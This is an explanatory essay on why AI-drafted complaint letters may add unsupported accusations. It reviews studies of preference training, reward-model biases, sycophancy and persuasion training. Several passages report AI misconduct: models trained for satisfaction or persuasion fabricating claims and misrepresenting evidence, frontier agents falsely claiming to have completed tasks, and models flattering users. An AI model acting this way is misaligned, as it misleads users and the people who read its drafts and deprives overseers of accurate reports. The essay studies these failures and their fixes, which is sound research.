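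*Organize the Web* (2025) introduces WebOrganizer, a tool that sorts web pages by topic and format. The paper applies it to a collection of 200 billion tokens, the word fragments that models process, and shows how the mix of pages changes after quality filtering. Labels like these could help researchers find complaint letters in a collection, but someone would still have to count the characterisations in them.

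None of these sources reports such a count. The American rule against conclusory statements suggests that lawyers write many of them, but it doesn't show how often, and most grievances never reach a court.

Published complaints are also an unusual sample. An employee's grievance normally stays in a personnel file, and a tenant's letter about a boiler stays with the landlord. The ones that reach the web come from people angry enough to post them, from court cases, or from websites that offer template letters. Even if those texts were full of accusations, ordinary complaints might be much milder.

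### Letters without their source accounts

Even if a model were trained on a representative sample of complaints and copied it perfectly, it could still produce unsupported characterisations, because the training text would normally contain the letters but not what their writers knew.

A person who writes "ongoing campaign" in their own grievance may remember five earlier incidents and mention only two. The phrase is a characterisation, but the writer can support it. A model trained on the finished letter learns only that grievances often contain such phrases. When it drafts from the four sentences of the Henderson account, it can use the phrase as often as people do, without the information that would justify it.

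This is probably the strongest point for the genre explanation. It explains how a model could add false implications without being any more dramatic than human complainants. It also means that people and models could use the same number of strong words but differ greatly in how many unsupported claims they make.

### AI-written complaints enter the pool

The sample is also changing. In *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) estimated the share of text that language models had written or substantially changed in 687,241 complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. Their method produces an estimate for the whole set without labelling individual complaints.

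Before ChatGPT, the method flagged about 1.5% of the text, which must have been false positives. By August 2023 the figure was 15.3%, and a year later it was 17.7%. Growth may have slowed because most people who wanted to use a chatbot for this were already doing so. Newer models may also be harder to detect, as Liang and colleagues point out, in which case the true share was higher.

The estimate rose to 18.2% in highly urbanised areas and 10.9% elsewhere, and it was slightly higher in areas where fewer people had degrees. These figures are for areas, so they don't show which individuals used a model.

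AI-assisted complaints also seem to read differently from others. *From Complaint Narratives to Monetary Relief* (2026) summarises research by Sang and Bae that found measurable linguistic differences. If developers train new models on these complaints, those models will learn the genre partly from older models' writing.

The effect could be small at first. Suppose, again with invented rates, that people write 6 characterisations per 100 words and models write 9. If models account for 18% of the training text, the average rises only to about 6.5. But the next model might exceed that average in turn, and the human share of the text might keep shrinking. A developer could also increase the effect by training on large amounts of model-generated text.

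Testing the genre explanation requires a baseline of complaints written by people, but a sample from 2024 would already contain a good deal of machine writing. In *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?*, Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in other genres by using only human texts from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

### How closely models match human writing

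If the complaints in its training text were the whole cause, a model's complaints should contain about as much characterisation as human ones. Linguists have compared model and human writing in news, fiction, academic prose and other kinds of text, but none of the studies below tested complaints. Most count grammatical features from a list that the linguist Douglas Biber drew up in 1988, so they measure style, not whether claims are supported.

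Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs write like humans?*, split human texts into chunks of about 500 words. They gave each model the first chunk, asked for 500 more words in the same style, and compared the result with what the human wrote next. The models included two sizes of Llama 3, each in a base version and an instruction-tuned version, which is trained further to answer questions and carry out requests.

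The base models used most features at close to human rates. The instruction-tuned models used present participial clauses two to five times as often as people did, with GPT-4o at the top of that range. In a complaint, such a clause makes it easy to attach a judgement to a fact, as in "she removed me from the account, disregarding my years of service". The tuned models also used 1.5 to 2 times as many nominalisations, nouns made from other words, such as "removal" from "remove".

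Vocabulary followed the same pattern. GPT-4o used "camaraderie" at 162 times the human rate, and "tapestry" appeared in 23% of its outputs. The Llama base models' word choices were much closer to people's. Reinhart and colleagues took this as a sign that instruction tuning had introduced the bias, and that the training text alone could not explain it.

Although the Llama base models came closer to human style, a simple classifier could still tell their writing from people's about 75% of the time. Larger models were no better than small ones at matching human style.

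*Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (Milička, Marklová and Cvrček, 2025) extended the comparison to 16 models, again by asking for a continuation. The base version of Llama 3.1 did best in English. On average, its style differed from the original about as much as the second half of a human writer's text differed from the first.

One of their examples resembles the problem in complaints. A memoirist reflects on how she used to say "hope so" as a kind of apology. Llama continued the passage in the same restrained voice, but GPT-4.5 wrote of "real, deep, soul-sustaining hope" and called it "brave, grounding, life-giving". Both models were given the same 500 words, so genre alone can't explain the extra adjectives.

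The benchmark also includes a dimension for overt persuasion, but it is of limited use for this question because it relies on grammatical signs such as "must", "will" and verbs like "demand". Adding "callously" to a letter would barely change the score. Even an old base model, davinci-002, differed significantly from people on this dimension, though it did well overall. The tuned version of Llama 3.1 failed completely on some texts, where its output clustered on the persuasive side of the scale.

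These experiments make the genre easy to identify because they give the model a long sample of text. Someone who asks for a complaint usually describes the document and leaves the style to the model. Nieth and colleagues tested something closer to this by giving seven instruction-tuned models a description of the situation instead of a text to continue. Their tests covered conversation, academic writing, how-to articles, fiction and news.

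No model came within the range of human variation in any of the five registers. The models closest to human writing in one register were not always the closest in another, so a good result for news is weak evidence about complaints. Giving the models up to three human examples helped in some cases but never brought them within the human range.

In almost every combination of model and register, the models used more adjectives in front of nouns and fewer past-tense verbs than people did. Both differences would matter in a complaint, where writers usually use the past tense to report what happened and often use adjectives to judge it. The essay study by Abdulhai and colleagues found the same tendency in text that models wrote themselves as in text they edited. Essays written by models used adjectives 33% more often than human essays.

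Instruction-tuned models write differently from people, but not always more forcefully. Nieth and colleagues found that human how-to articles and fiction tended to score higher on overt persuasion than the models' versions. In the study by Reinhart and colleagues, GPT-4o used softening words such as "barely" and "nearly" more often than people did.

Gude and colleagues also compared opening paragraphs from the *New York Times* with versions that models wrote from the headline and the first three words. The journalists used more attribution, such as "Critics said", and more constructions that tie a text to particular places and times. Newer instruction-tuned models tended to avoid names, dates and measurements, while older base models were closer to the journalists in this respect.

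That comparison is confounded because the tuned models were also newer than the base models and received different prompts. They may also have left out dates because the headline didn't supply any, which would be sensible. A model drafting a complaint has the dates in the source account, so the same model might well include them.

### What an excess over human complaints would mean

Together, these studies suggest that learning from human text can bring a model fairly close to human style, and that later training often moves it away again. The genre explanation can therefore account for a level of characterisation similar to that in human complaints. If an assistant's complaints contain clearly more characterisation than people's do, something else must be adding the excess.

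In the earlier invented example, grievance letters contain 6 characterisations per 100 words, so a model that averaged 9 would exceed any mixture of letters and logs. But it might be imitating another kind of complaint. If demand-letter templates contain 12 per 100 words, a model that wrote every complaint as a demand letter could easily reach 9. Before ruling out the genre explanation, a researcher would therefore need a separate human baseline for each kind of document the model might be copying.

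The way a model chooses its words could also make characterisations more common in its drafts than in its training text. Suppose that 40% of human writers put "blatant" before "discrimination", and that no other choice is as common. A model that always picks the most probable word would write "blatant" every time. Developers control this with a setting called temperature. At zero, the model always picks the most probable word, and higher values allow more variety. Milička and colleagues compared settings of 0 and 1 and found no systematic effect on style, although one version of GPT-3.5 matched human style very well at 1 and very badly at 0. Temperature is therefore unlikely to be the main cause.

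If the assistant's complaints contained as much characterisation as human ones, that wouldn't prove the genre explanation either. The base model might use less characterisation than people do, and later training might happen to raise it to the human level. Comparing checkpoints from one model's training could reveal this, but measuring only the finished assistant could not.

The comparisons of base and tuned models also don't show which part of the later training is responsible. Instruction tuning can include supervised fine-tuning and preference optimisation, and Reinhart and colleagues could not separate their effects because the developers had not published enough about how they tuned their models. The researchers suggest that the cause could be the preferences of the people who rated the answers, or the kinds of task, such as summarisation, that the developers used for tuning.

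## Does preference training reward persuasive drafts?

The people who rate a model's answers did not witness the events. Suppose a rater sees the Henderson account and two draft complaints. One stays close to the account's four sentences, and the other is the letter with "callously", "blatant discrimination" and "ongoing campaign". The rater can tell within seconds which letter is more forceful and sounds more like a lawyer's. They would have to check the letter against the account line by line to discover that the account mentions no campaign. Even then they might let the phrase pass, because someone who complains about a manager may well have more to tell.

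Preference optimisation could therefore favour forceful letters even if no rater approves of invention. A rater who cares about accuracy may miss an unsupported phrase, or notice it and still think the letter is better overall.

How much this matters depends on whether raters, or the reward models trained on their choices, favour forceful drafts, and on how much training exaggerates that preference. We can answer the second question fairly clearly from the mathematics of the training.

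### From choices to scores

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, set out the usual way of linking choices to scores, which is called the Bradley–Terry model:

> P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the rewards, the scores that the reward model gives the two answers, and exp(x) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power x. How often each answer wins depends only on the gap between the scores. If the gap is zero, each answer wins half the comparisons. With a gap of 0.5, the higher-scoring answer wins 62% of them, and with a gap of 2, it wins 88%.

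The developer adjusts the reward model until these probabilities fit the raters' choices. The scores therefore reflect how often people chose an answer, but not why. If raters choose forceful complaints in 62% of comparisons, the reward model can learn to score them 0.5 higher, whether the raters liked the clear layout, the confident tone or the invented campaign.

### From scores to drafts

The developer then trains the assistant to write answers that score well. An assistant trained on the score alone could drift into odd text that happens to suit the reward model, so the usual objective includes a penalty for moving away from the reference model, which is the assistant as it stood before this stage. A number called β sets the weight of the penalty. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives the solution that best balances reward and penalty, which in words is:

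> new probability = old probability × exp(reward / β) ÷ Z

For each prompt, Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. A small β means a light penalty, so the rewards have a stronger effect. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) used this link between rewards and probabilities to train a model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. Both methods have the same optimum, so the formula applies to either.

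For two drafts that answer the same prompt, Z cancels out, and training multiplies the odds between them by exp(gap / β). The following case uses invented numbers:

1. Raters choose the forceful draft over a measured one in 62% of comparisons, so the reward model learns a gap of 0.5.
2. Before this stage, the model writes one forceful draft for every four measured ones. The odds are 1 to 4, and 20% of drafts are forceful.
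3. With β = 0.1, training multiplies the odds by exp(0.5 / 0.1), or exp(5), which is about 148.
4. The new odds are 148 to 4, or about 37 to 1, so 97% of drafts are now forceful.

Raters preferred the measured draft in nearly four in ten comparisons, yet such drafts have almost disappeared from the model's output. A mild preference among raters can therefore produce nearly uniform behaviour in the model.

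The result depends heavily on β. If β were 0.5, the same gap would multiply the odds by only 2.7, and about 40% of drafts would be forceful. If β were 1, the share would be 29%. Real training also stops short of the exact optimum, so the formula predicts the direction of the change more reliably than its size.

The effect also depends on how often the reference model already wrote forceful drafts, because the formula multiplies that model's existing probabilities. If it wrote one only once in 100 attempts, the same training would raise the share to about 60%. If it did so once in 10,000, the share would reach only about 1.5%, and a draft with zero probability would stay at zero. The genre prior learned from the training text may therefore supply the forceful letters, and preference optimisation may then multiply them through the raters' choices. This is one way an assistant's complaints could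 end up with more characterisation than the human complaints it learned from.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) proved a general version of this in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is a common form of preference optimisation.) They were studying models that agree with a user's false beliefs, but their theorem covers any measurable feature of an answer, which could include the number of unsupported characterisations. When training reaches its optimum, it increases a feature if and only if that feature correlates with high reward among the answers the earlier model would give. Picking the highest-scoring of several drafts, with no further training, has a similar effect.

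They also note that under strong optimisation, the few answers with the highest scores count for far more than the rest. A developer who finds that forceful drafts score no better than measured ones on average could therefore still train a model to write forceful drafts more often, if the highest-scoring drafts are forceful.

### What reward models prefer

None of this shows that raters like forceful complaints, and there appears to be no published study of whether they do. The closest evidence comes from tests of reward models on ordinary questions.

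Bharadwaj and colleagues tested five features of style: length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and excessive agreement with the user. For each feature, they had a model rewrite answers to 100 questions, exaggerating that feature. The model then rewrote each result without the exaggeration, so that both versions had been rewritten and differed mainly in the feature. Three people judged each pair, and the researchers compared the majority view with the choices of four reward models and three commercial models used as judges.

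The models preferred the exaggerated version in more than 60% of cases and disagreed with the human majority in 39.4%. On jargon and vagueness, reward models disagreed with the majority more than 50% of the time. Jargon is the feature closest to the legalistic language that employers complain about in AI-drafted grievances. In the paper's example of jargon, a plain sentence about exercise and blood pressure becomes one about "hemodynamic homeostasis".

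The researchers then looked for the source of these preferences in the reward models' training data. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons, when only one of the two answers contained jargon, people chose it 54.4% of the time. If a reward model learned exactly this small preference, the reward gap would be about 0.18, and training with β at 0.1 would multiply the odds of jargon by nearly six. The reward models favoured the five features more than people did. On the rewritten pairs, the features had an average correlation of +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with human ones.

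To correct this, Bharadwaj and colleagues took comparisons in which neither answer had the feature, rewrote the losing answer to add it, and kept the original winner as the preferred answer. Retraining on these new examples taught the reward models not to favour an answer for features such as jargon.

| Measure | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Average disagreement with the human majority | 39.4% | 32.5% |
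| Average difference from people in how often the model chose the exaggerated version | 20.5 points | 10.0 points |
| Disagreement on list formatting | 12.6% | 17.3% |
| Disagreement on excessive agreement with the user | 40.6% | 44.4% |

Retraining reduced disagreement between the reward models and people by 22.8 points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, and hardly changed the models' scores on a general benchmark. It worked where the models had favoured a feature more than people did. For formatting and agreement, where they had not, the results got slightly worse because retraining pushed the models too far the other way.

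These tests did not cover forcefulness or unsupported claims. Researchers could fairly easily apply the method to complaints by adding "callously" to the losing draft and leaving the winning one unchanged, but nobody seems to have tried it.

### A preference for confident wording

Reward models' bias against hedging is more relevant to complaints. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, including the top model on a widely used ranking, on questions with known answers. They began some answers with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" and left others direct. All five models ranked confident wrong answers above hedged wrong ones, whereas an ideal reward model would do the reverse because the hedge warns the reader. Their accuracy in picking the right answer over a wrong one also fell by an average of 22.6% when the right answer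 was the hedged one.

The Henderson complaint involves the same kind of choice, between "I believe my age was part of the reason" and "She removed me because of my age". A reward model with this bias would probably score the unhedged sentence higher, but this is an inference from quiz questions. A reward model might treat a hedge in a complaint differently because it is the declarant's, while the hedge in the experiment expresses the assistant's doubt about its own answer.

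Fein and colleagues found a correction that takes fairly little compute. They compared each reward model's internal activity on hedged and direct answers, took the average difference as a direction, and removed that direction before the model calculated its score. This reduced the penalty for hedging in all five models without lowering their average accuracy on a general benchmark. After the change, the models still preferred direct answers where they had ranked the answers correctly, and preferred hedged ones where they had not. The researchers did not test how much of the original bias an assistant would pick up in training.

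In *BIASREDUCER*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested that step for other features. Their method edits the last layer of a reward model so that its scores depend less on features such as length, confidence and agreement with the user. They then trained two small assistants, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B, once with an original reward model and once with the edited one. Claude Sonnet 5 judged the results.

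With the original reward model, Qwen's score for unnecessary verbosity rose from 0.53 to 0.74, and the average length of its answers rose from 274 words to 331. With the edited one, verbosity was 0.58 and answers averaged 285 words. Sycophancy also rose in both assistants under the original reward model and fell below its starting level under the edited one. Judged quality was higher with the edited reward model than with the original for Qwen, and almost the same for Llama.

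This is good evidence that an assistant picks up a reward model's stylistic biases and that correcting the reward model can remove much of the effect, because the comparison changes only the scores and keeps the assistant and training method fixed. But Liu and colleagues did not report how confident the trained assistants sounded, so the verbosity result is only indirect evidence of how often they would use words like "blatant" or "deliberately" after such a correction.

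A reward can also favour a whole register. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) describes a model trained on moral dilemmas with a reward that it generated itself. Between its first and second pass through the dilemmas, the model shifted from exploring the question to giving verdicts, and it used fewer arguments with "because" and more obligations with "must". Words like "must" were more strongly associated with reward than any other feature in the study. Half of the features that changed reliably were significantly associated with reward, and 82% of those moved in the rewarded direction.

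The other features show that style can change in ways the reward doesn't favour. Bullet points, for example, became more common even though the reward slightly disfavoured them. The reward also came from the model itself, so the study shows how a reward can produce a categorical tone, but not that human raters would choose one.

### Training for satisfied users

In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied how preference training affects an assistant's honesty. They use "bullshit" as the philosopher Harry Frankfurt did, to mean speech that is indifferent to whether it is true. Their main test has 1,200 scenarios set in a simulated shop. A customer who can see only the prices asks the assistant about a product's features, and the assistant has all or some of the information. The researchers compared Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b with versions of each trained to satisfy users.

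The training succeeded by its own measure, with more than 80% of answers now receiving the top satisfaction rating, 48% more than before. But all four kinds of misleading language the researchers counted also became more common.

| Kind of language | Shop | 100 assistant roles | Political statements | Nearest equivalent in a complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paltering: true statements chosen to mislead | +57.8% | +7.9% | +4.1% | Leaving out the manager's explanation |
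| Unverified claims: assertions without evidence | +55.6% | +9.4% | +4.2% | "Ongoing campaign", "because of my age" |
| Empty rhetoric: fluent wording with no substance | +39.8% | +9.4% | +6.1% | "Blatant", at least in part |
| Weasel words: vague terms that avoid commitment | +26.8% | +9.9% | +9.8% | "She may have suggested" |

Unverified claims are the closest match to unsupported characterisations, and would include a claimed pattern, motive or cause that the declarant never mentioned. Empty rhetoric overlaps loosely with evaluative words, because a word like "callously" does have substance. Paltering works by selection, so a complaint could palter without containing a single unsupported characterisation. For example, it could quote the remark about energy and omit an innocent reason that the declarant had also reported.

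Weasel words make a statement weaker and vaguer, while the additions in the Henderson draft make it stronger. The training increased both kinds of wording, and on the political statements, weasel words increased the most. The study is therefore better evidence that rewarding satisfaction makes a model less faithful to the facts than that it always makes the result more forceful.

*RLHS* (2025), an earlier paper with several of the same authors, is the source of both the trained models and the shop scenarios, so the largest increases come from the setting closest to the training. The rises of 4% to 10% in the other columns are probably a better guide to an unrelated task such as drafting a complaint.

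One part of the experiment resembles drafting from a short account. The researchers varied whether the assistant knew that a product had the feature the customer wanted, knew that it didn't, or had no information. With no information, Llama-3-8b claimed that the feature was present in 20.9% of cases before training and 84.5% after. When it knew that the feature was missing, false claims rose from 11.8% to 67.9%.

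The training had thus taught the model to fill gaps with whatever the customer hoped to hear. The Henderson account has similar gaps, since it doesn't mention earlier incidents or what the manager meant. The researchers also estimated what the model believed from the probabilities it gave to answers on multiple-choice questions. These beliefs changed much less than the model's statements, which came to depend less on them.

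The labels may be unreliable. An AI judge, o3-mini, decided which answers contained each kind of language. When people labelled the same kind of material, they hardly agreed with one another, with a chance-corrected score similar to Cohen's kappa of between 0.03 and 0.18. The judge matched the majority of human raters in 70% to 90% of cases. The figures for false claims about a product are more reliable because the researchers knew the right answer in those cases.

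Unsupported claims in a draft may come from the model's instructions as well as from its training on raters' preferences. When Liang and colleagues told existing models to serve both the user and an institution with interests of its own, unverified claims rose by 26.1% in GPT-4o-mini and 26.7% in Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with no further training.

### Training a model to persuade

The simulated shop rewards an assistant for pleasing the person it is talking to, but a complaint also has to persuade someone else. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained models to persuade, using records of criminal trials at the Old Bailey in London between 1674 and 1913. Two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, played the prosecutor. Each had a fixed list of evidence and three turns to persuade a juror, played by a larger model, to convict.

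After each turn the juror stated how likely it was to convict, and the prosecutor's reward was almost entirely the change in that number from start to finish. The reward did not depend on whether the prosecutor kept to the evidence. Because the evidence list was fixed, the researchers could check each claim against it, as one could check a complaint against a source account.

Training made the prosecutors far more persuasive. Qwen3-8B raised a juror's estimate of the chance of conviction from a starting point of 10% by 37 percentage points before training and by 86 afterwards. Fabricated claims also rose, from about one per trial to more than six after 100 training steps. The habit of fabricating carried over to two settings outside the training, where the models had to persuade a buyer to view a house and a patient to change their diet.

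Misrepresentation and direct pressure on the juror to change its mind also grew sharply. Misrepresentation, which distorts evidence that is on the list, is the closest tactic to characterisation, because changing "said" to "admitted" distorts a real remark without inventing an event.

Qwen3-4B used false information more often when it was trained against a harder audience. By the end of training, it did so in 73% of trials with a juror who started out undecided, and in close to 100% with the sceptical juror. Honest tactics such as logical argument were also associated with larger changes of belief, so dishonesty was not the only way to earn the reward, but the reward did not distinguish between honest and dishonest tactics.

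The models also became worse at recognising their own fabrications. When the researchers asked each model whether fabricated claims from the trials were true, later versions accepted more of them than earlier versions. The models also made more mistakes when asked in the middle of the prosecution than outside it. Some of the fabrication may therefore have been error rather than deceit, at least in the sense that the model could not identify the claim as false when asked.

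Wei and colleagues tried several fixes:

- **Instructions.** A list of acceptable and unacceptable tactics in the prompt reduced the number of manipulative tactics per trial by 6.2% for the smaller model and 13.8% for the larger one before persuasion training began. The effect faded as training went on, and the models' written reasoning showed that they knew which tactics the list prohibited.
- **Honest examples.** Supervised fine-tuning on 614 clean prosecutions lowered the starting level further, especially for the smaller model when the examples came from GPT-5.4-mini. This too wore off under the same reward, though not completely.
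- **Penalties.** The researchers subtracted 0.3 from the reward for each manipulative tactic that an AI auditor found. With the instructions also in the prompt, the number of tactics fell by 56.7% and 55.3% after 200 steps. Adding the examples from GPT-5.4-mini brought the reductions to 72.1% and 60.5%.
- **Better detection.** Extra training made the models almost perfect at identifying fabricated claims, but they used about as many manipulative tactics as before.

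The combination of instructions, examples and penalties gave the best balance, but the penalised models became only moderately more persuasive than they had been at the start, and far less so than the models trained on persuasion alone. Most of the improvement came from fewer coercive tactics, such as threats and pressure. False information and misrepresentation, which matter most in a complaint, were harder to remove. The auditor that set the penalties also measured the final results, so some of the reduction could come from the models learning what that auditor tends to miss.

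The result is strong evidence that rewarding persuasion without checking the facts can lead a model to invent facts. It is weaker evidence about ordinary assistants, because most people who rate a draft letter can only guess whether it would persuade an employer. The instruction to act as a prosecutor is also much more explicit than a request for help with a grievance.

### Do current assistants have the same problem?

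The models in these training experiments are small and open, and the researchers mostly trained them on a single narrow reward. A commercial assistant learns from many kinds of feedback at once, some of which penalises unsupported claims. According to *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), OpenAI reported reducing o3's false claims by training the model on impossible tasks and rewarding it for admitting failure.

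The same paper suggests that such training has not solved the problem. Its researchers gave later models, the GPT-5.6 family, review tasks to carry out on their own. In runs where a model had not finished the review, it claimed to have completed it 48.4% of the time and gave a misleading report 93.6% of the time. These claims concern the model's own work, which there is an incentive to present as finished. They show that a frontier model can still overstate things after training against it, but not that it will exaggerate what a manager did. The results also don't show how the GPT-5.6 models would have behaved without that training.

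Evidence from successive checkpoints shows more directly how preference optimisation affects fidelity. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* tested how models from several developers summarised documents. The documents came in pairs that were identical except for one claim, which the model would accept in one version and reject in the other. The researchers measured how much less often a model faithfully reported the claim it would reject than the one it would accept.

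For Tulu-3 70B, an open model with released intermediate checkpoints, this gap grew from 4.2 percentage points after supervised fine-tuning to 31.2 after preference optimisation. On documents about safety and social bias, the share of faithful summaries fell from 90.9% to 36.3%. In 46.9% of cases the model now reported the opposite of the source without warning.

So preference optimisation can make a model much less faithful to a text, even when fidelity is the whole task. But the direction of the change does not fit the explanation for complaints. The models were suppressing or reversing claims they disagreed with, probably because the comparisons had penalised passing on a harmful claim more than misreporting it. A model drafting the Henderson letter has no belief about what the manager did. On moral, political and other subjects where the models had no firm belief, their direct summaries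 were faithful at least 86.6% of the time. This kind of damage might not affect most grievances, or it might soften an accusation that the declarant really made.

*Honesty Is a Race* (2026) suggests that the reward can be designed to avoid this problem. It offers a way to check before training whether a reward will teach a model to make claims it cannot support, and a training schedule that prevents this. The experiments used small models on a synthetic task, computer code and school mathematics, where a program can verify the answer. A program cannot verify a word like "callously" in the same way, and the paper does not test larger models or open-ended writing.

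*RLHS* instead changes what the rater sees before giving feedback, by showing what happened to a simulated user who followed the assistant's advice. Assistants trained on this feedback served users better than those trained on immediate reactions, and users remained highly satisfied. A rater who compared the two Henderson letters in this way might learn that the personnel department had asked for dates and details of the "ongoing campaign", and that the declarant had none.

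## Does the model infer that the user wants to win?

A sensible reading of the request can also lead a model to write a forceful complaint. People who ask for a formal complaint usually want something to happen, such as a refund, an apology or a change of manager. A friend who knew something about office politics might read the Henderson account and write the strongest letter they could, assuming the person needed it. An assistant that has learned to infer what people want from short requests might do the same. It would then include "callously" for its expected effect on the personnel department.

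Assistants have to infer what users want. A user who writes four sentences and adds "turn this into a formal complaint" hasn't said who will read the letter, how long it should be or what they hope to get from it. Assuming that they want to win is probably right more often than not. But the same request could come from someone who wants a dated record in case it happens again, or who wants the Henderson account back and will have to keep working with the manager.

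### Choosing between drafts

We can describe this explanation as a choice of the draft with the highest expected value:

> expected value of a draft = Σ P(goal | request) × value of the draft for that goal

The sum is over the goals the person might have. Suppose there are only two goals, winning and keeping a record, and two possible drafts. The plain draft stays close to the source account, and the characterised draft is like the Henderson letter. All the values are invented.

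| Draft | Value if the person wants to win | Value if they want a record |
|---|---|---|
| Characterised | 1 | 0 |
| Plain | 0.7 | 1 |

Let p be the probability that the person wants to win.

1. The characterised draft has an expected value of 1 × p + 0 × (1 − p), which is p.
2. The plain draft has an expected value of 0.7 × p + 1 × (1 − p), which is 1 − 0.3p.
3. The characterised draft comes out ahead when p is greater than 1 − 0.3p, which means when p is above about 0.77.

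If p is 0.9, the characterised draft scores 0.9 and the plain one 0.73. If p is 0.6, they score 0.6 and 0.82. So a phrase like "for my own records" could lead the model to write the plain draft instead, if it lowered p far enough.

If a plain draft is worth v to someone who wants to win, and the other values stay the same, the threshold is 1 / (2 − v).

| Value of a plain draft to someone who wants to win | Probability of "win" above which the characterised draft is chosen |
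|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.63 |
| 0.7 | 0.77 |
| 0.9 | 0.91 |
| 1 | Never |

In the last row, a plain draft serves the person as well as an accusing one, so even certainty about their goal cannot justify the accusations. A model could therefore go wrong by misjudging what the person wants, or by judging that correctly but overrating how much characterisation helps them.

There is usually also an option between a bare report and a full accusation, such as a draft that says "I believe my age was part of the reason". That draft might be worth 0.9 to someone who wants to win and 0.8 to someone who wants a record. It would then beat both other drafts whenever p was between 0.5 and about 0.89. An assistant that is unsure of the user's goal would therefore often do best to present the accusation as the user's belief.

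The formula describes the model's behaviour, not its internal workings. A model could write as if it were weighing up goals without storing a probability for "win" or calculating a value for anything. Preference training could produce the same pattern if raters put themselves in the complainant's place and picked the letter they thought would succeed.

### What developers ask of their models

Developers want their models to infer unstated aims, within limits. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which the company published in January 2026 and uses to train its Claude models, says that Claude should interpret a request "neither too literally nor too liberally". Someone who asks for a word that means happy may want several options, so offering only one could be too literal. Someone who asks for help with the flow of an essay probably doesn't want radical changes, so substantive edits to the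 content would be too liberal.

The essay example is close to the complaint case because in both the person supplies the content and asks for help with the form. By that standard, "ongoing campaign" is plainly a substantive edit. But someone who requests a formal complaint is asking for more than better flow, and the essay example doesn't show how much more.

The constitution also asks Claude to consider the person's final goals. A programmer who wants one bug fixed presumably wants the whole program to work, so Claude should point out other bugs it notices, but not necessarily fix them. For the Henderson account, the equivalent would be to tell the person that the remark about energy might support a claim of age discrimination, and let them decide whether to make it. Anthropic also warns Claude against assuming too much about what a user "really" wants, and tells it to ask when a request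 is genuinely ambiguous.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the corresponding document for its models, lists misunderstanding the task as one way an assistant might pursue the wrong objective. In its example, a user says "clean up my desktop" and the assistant deletes all the files. In a post about an earlier version, OpenAI said it wanted the assistant to work out what the user is trying to achieve, check anything that is unclear, and offer criticism where it would help.

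Current assistants probably do look for a goal behind a request, since these documents show that their developers mean them to. The documents are much weaker evidence of what an assistant does once it has inferred a goal, because they set out intentions, and Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's behaviour might not always match them. A model that wrote the Henderson draft would be following the advice to consider the person's goals but ignoring the advice on how far to go.

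### Taking the user's side

A model might also favour the user without inferring their goal. This is sycophancy, the tendency to agree with, flatter or side with the user regardless of the merits. In a complaint, it can look exactly like intent inference because both lead to accusations against the manager.

Suppose instead that the person writes, "I only want an accurate record, and I may have misread her." A model acting on that goal would write a plain account, while a sycophantic model might assure them that they had read her correctly and write the letter as if they had. Or suppose that a union representative asks for the complaint on a member's behalf. The representative wants to win, so intent inference would still favour a forceful letter, but they have no hurt feelings of their own for the model to validate.

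Cheng, Lee and colleagues studied this kind of validation in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025). They measured how often 11 models explicitly endorsed a user's action, counting only answers that took a position on it. On general requests for personal advice, people endorsed the action in 39% of cases. The models' rate was on average 47% higher, though the paper does not make clear whether this is a relative increase or a difference in percentage points.

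The researchers also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. They chose only posts whose writers the community had judged to be in the wrong. In 51% of these cases, the models answered that the writer was not at fault.

Someone who asks whether they behaved badly is asking for a judgement, so a model that sides with them regardless seems to ignore their goal. But the intent explanation could still hold if many people who ask this hope for reassurance and the model has correctly inferred it. If the inferred goal is "to hear that I was right", intent inference and sycophancy produce the same answer. The two explanations clearly differ only when the goal concerns something outside the conversation, such as the outcome of a grievance.

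Cheng and colleagues then tested the effect of sycophantic answers on 1,604 people. In one experiment, 804 participants read about a conflict and an AI response to it, and answered as if they were the person in the wrong. In the other, 800 participants spent eight rounds discussing a conflict from their own lives with a model set up to be either sycophantic or not.

| Difference between the sycophantic and non-sycophantic groups, on a 7-point scale | Imagined conflict | Own conflict |
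|---|---|---|
| How far they thought they were in the right | +2.04 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.45 | −0.49 |

Participants in both experiments rated the sycophantic responses about 9% higher for quality, so developers who train on users' ratings may end up with a sycophantic model. The sycophantic responses were also less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view.

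This matters for complaints because people may discuss a dispute with an assistant before they ask for a letter. After the assistant has agreed with them a few times, someone who began with "she said they needed someone with more energy" might write that the manager had been callous and had it in for them. The draft would then match the user's account, even though the model had helped produce the characterisation.

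### The same dispute with the sides swapped

In the Reddit cases, the models had heard only the user's version. Christian and Mazor (2026) removed that problem in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*. They wrote 60 disputes over matters such as overhanging trees, inheritance, roommates and work. For each dispute, they drew up a set of facts and wrote two paragraphs, one from each party's point of view.

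The model always received both paragraphs, one labelled "my side" and the other "their side", and had to answer in one word whether it sided with "You" or "Them". The researchers then swapped the labels and varied which story came first. A model that judged only the content would favour the same party whichever one was the user.

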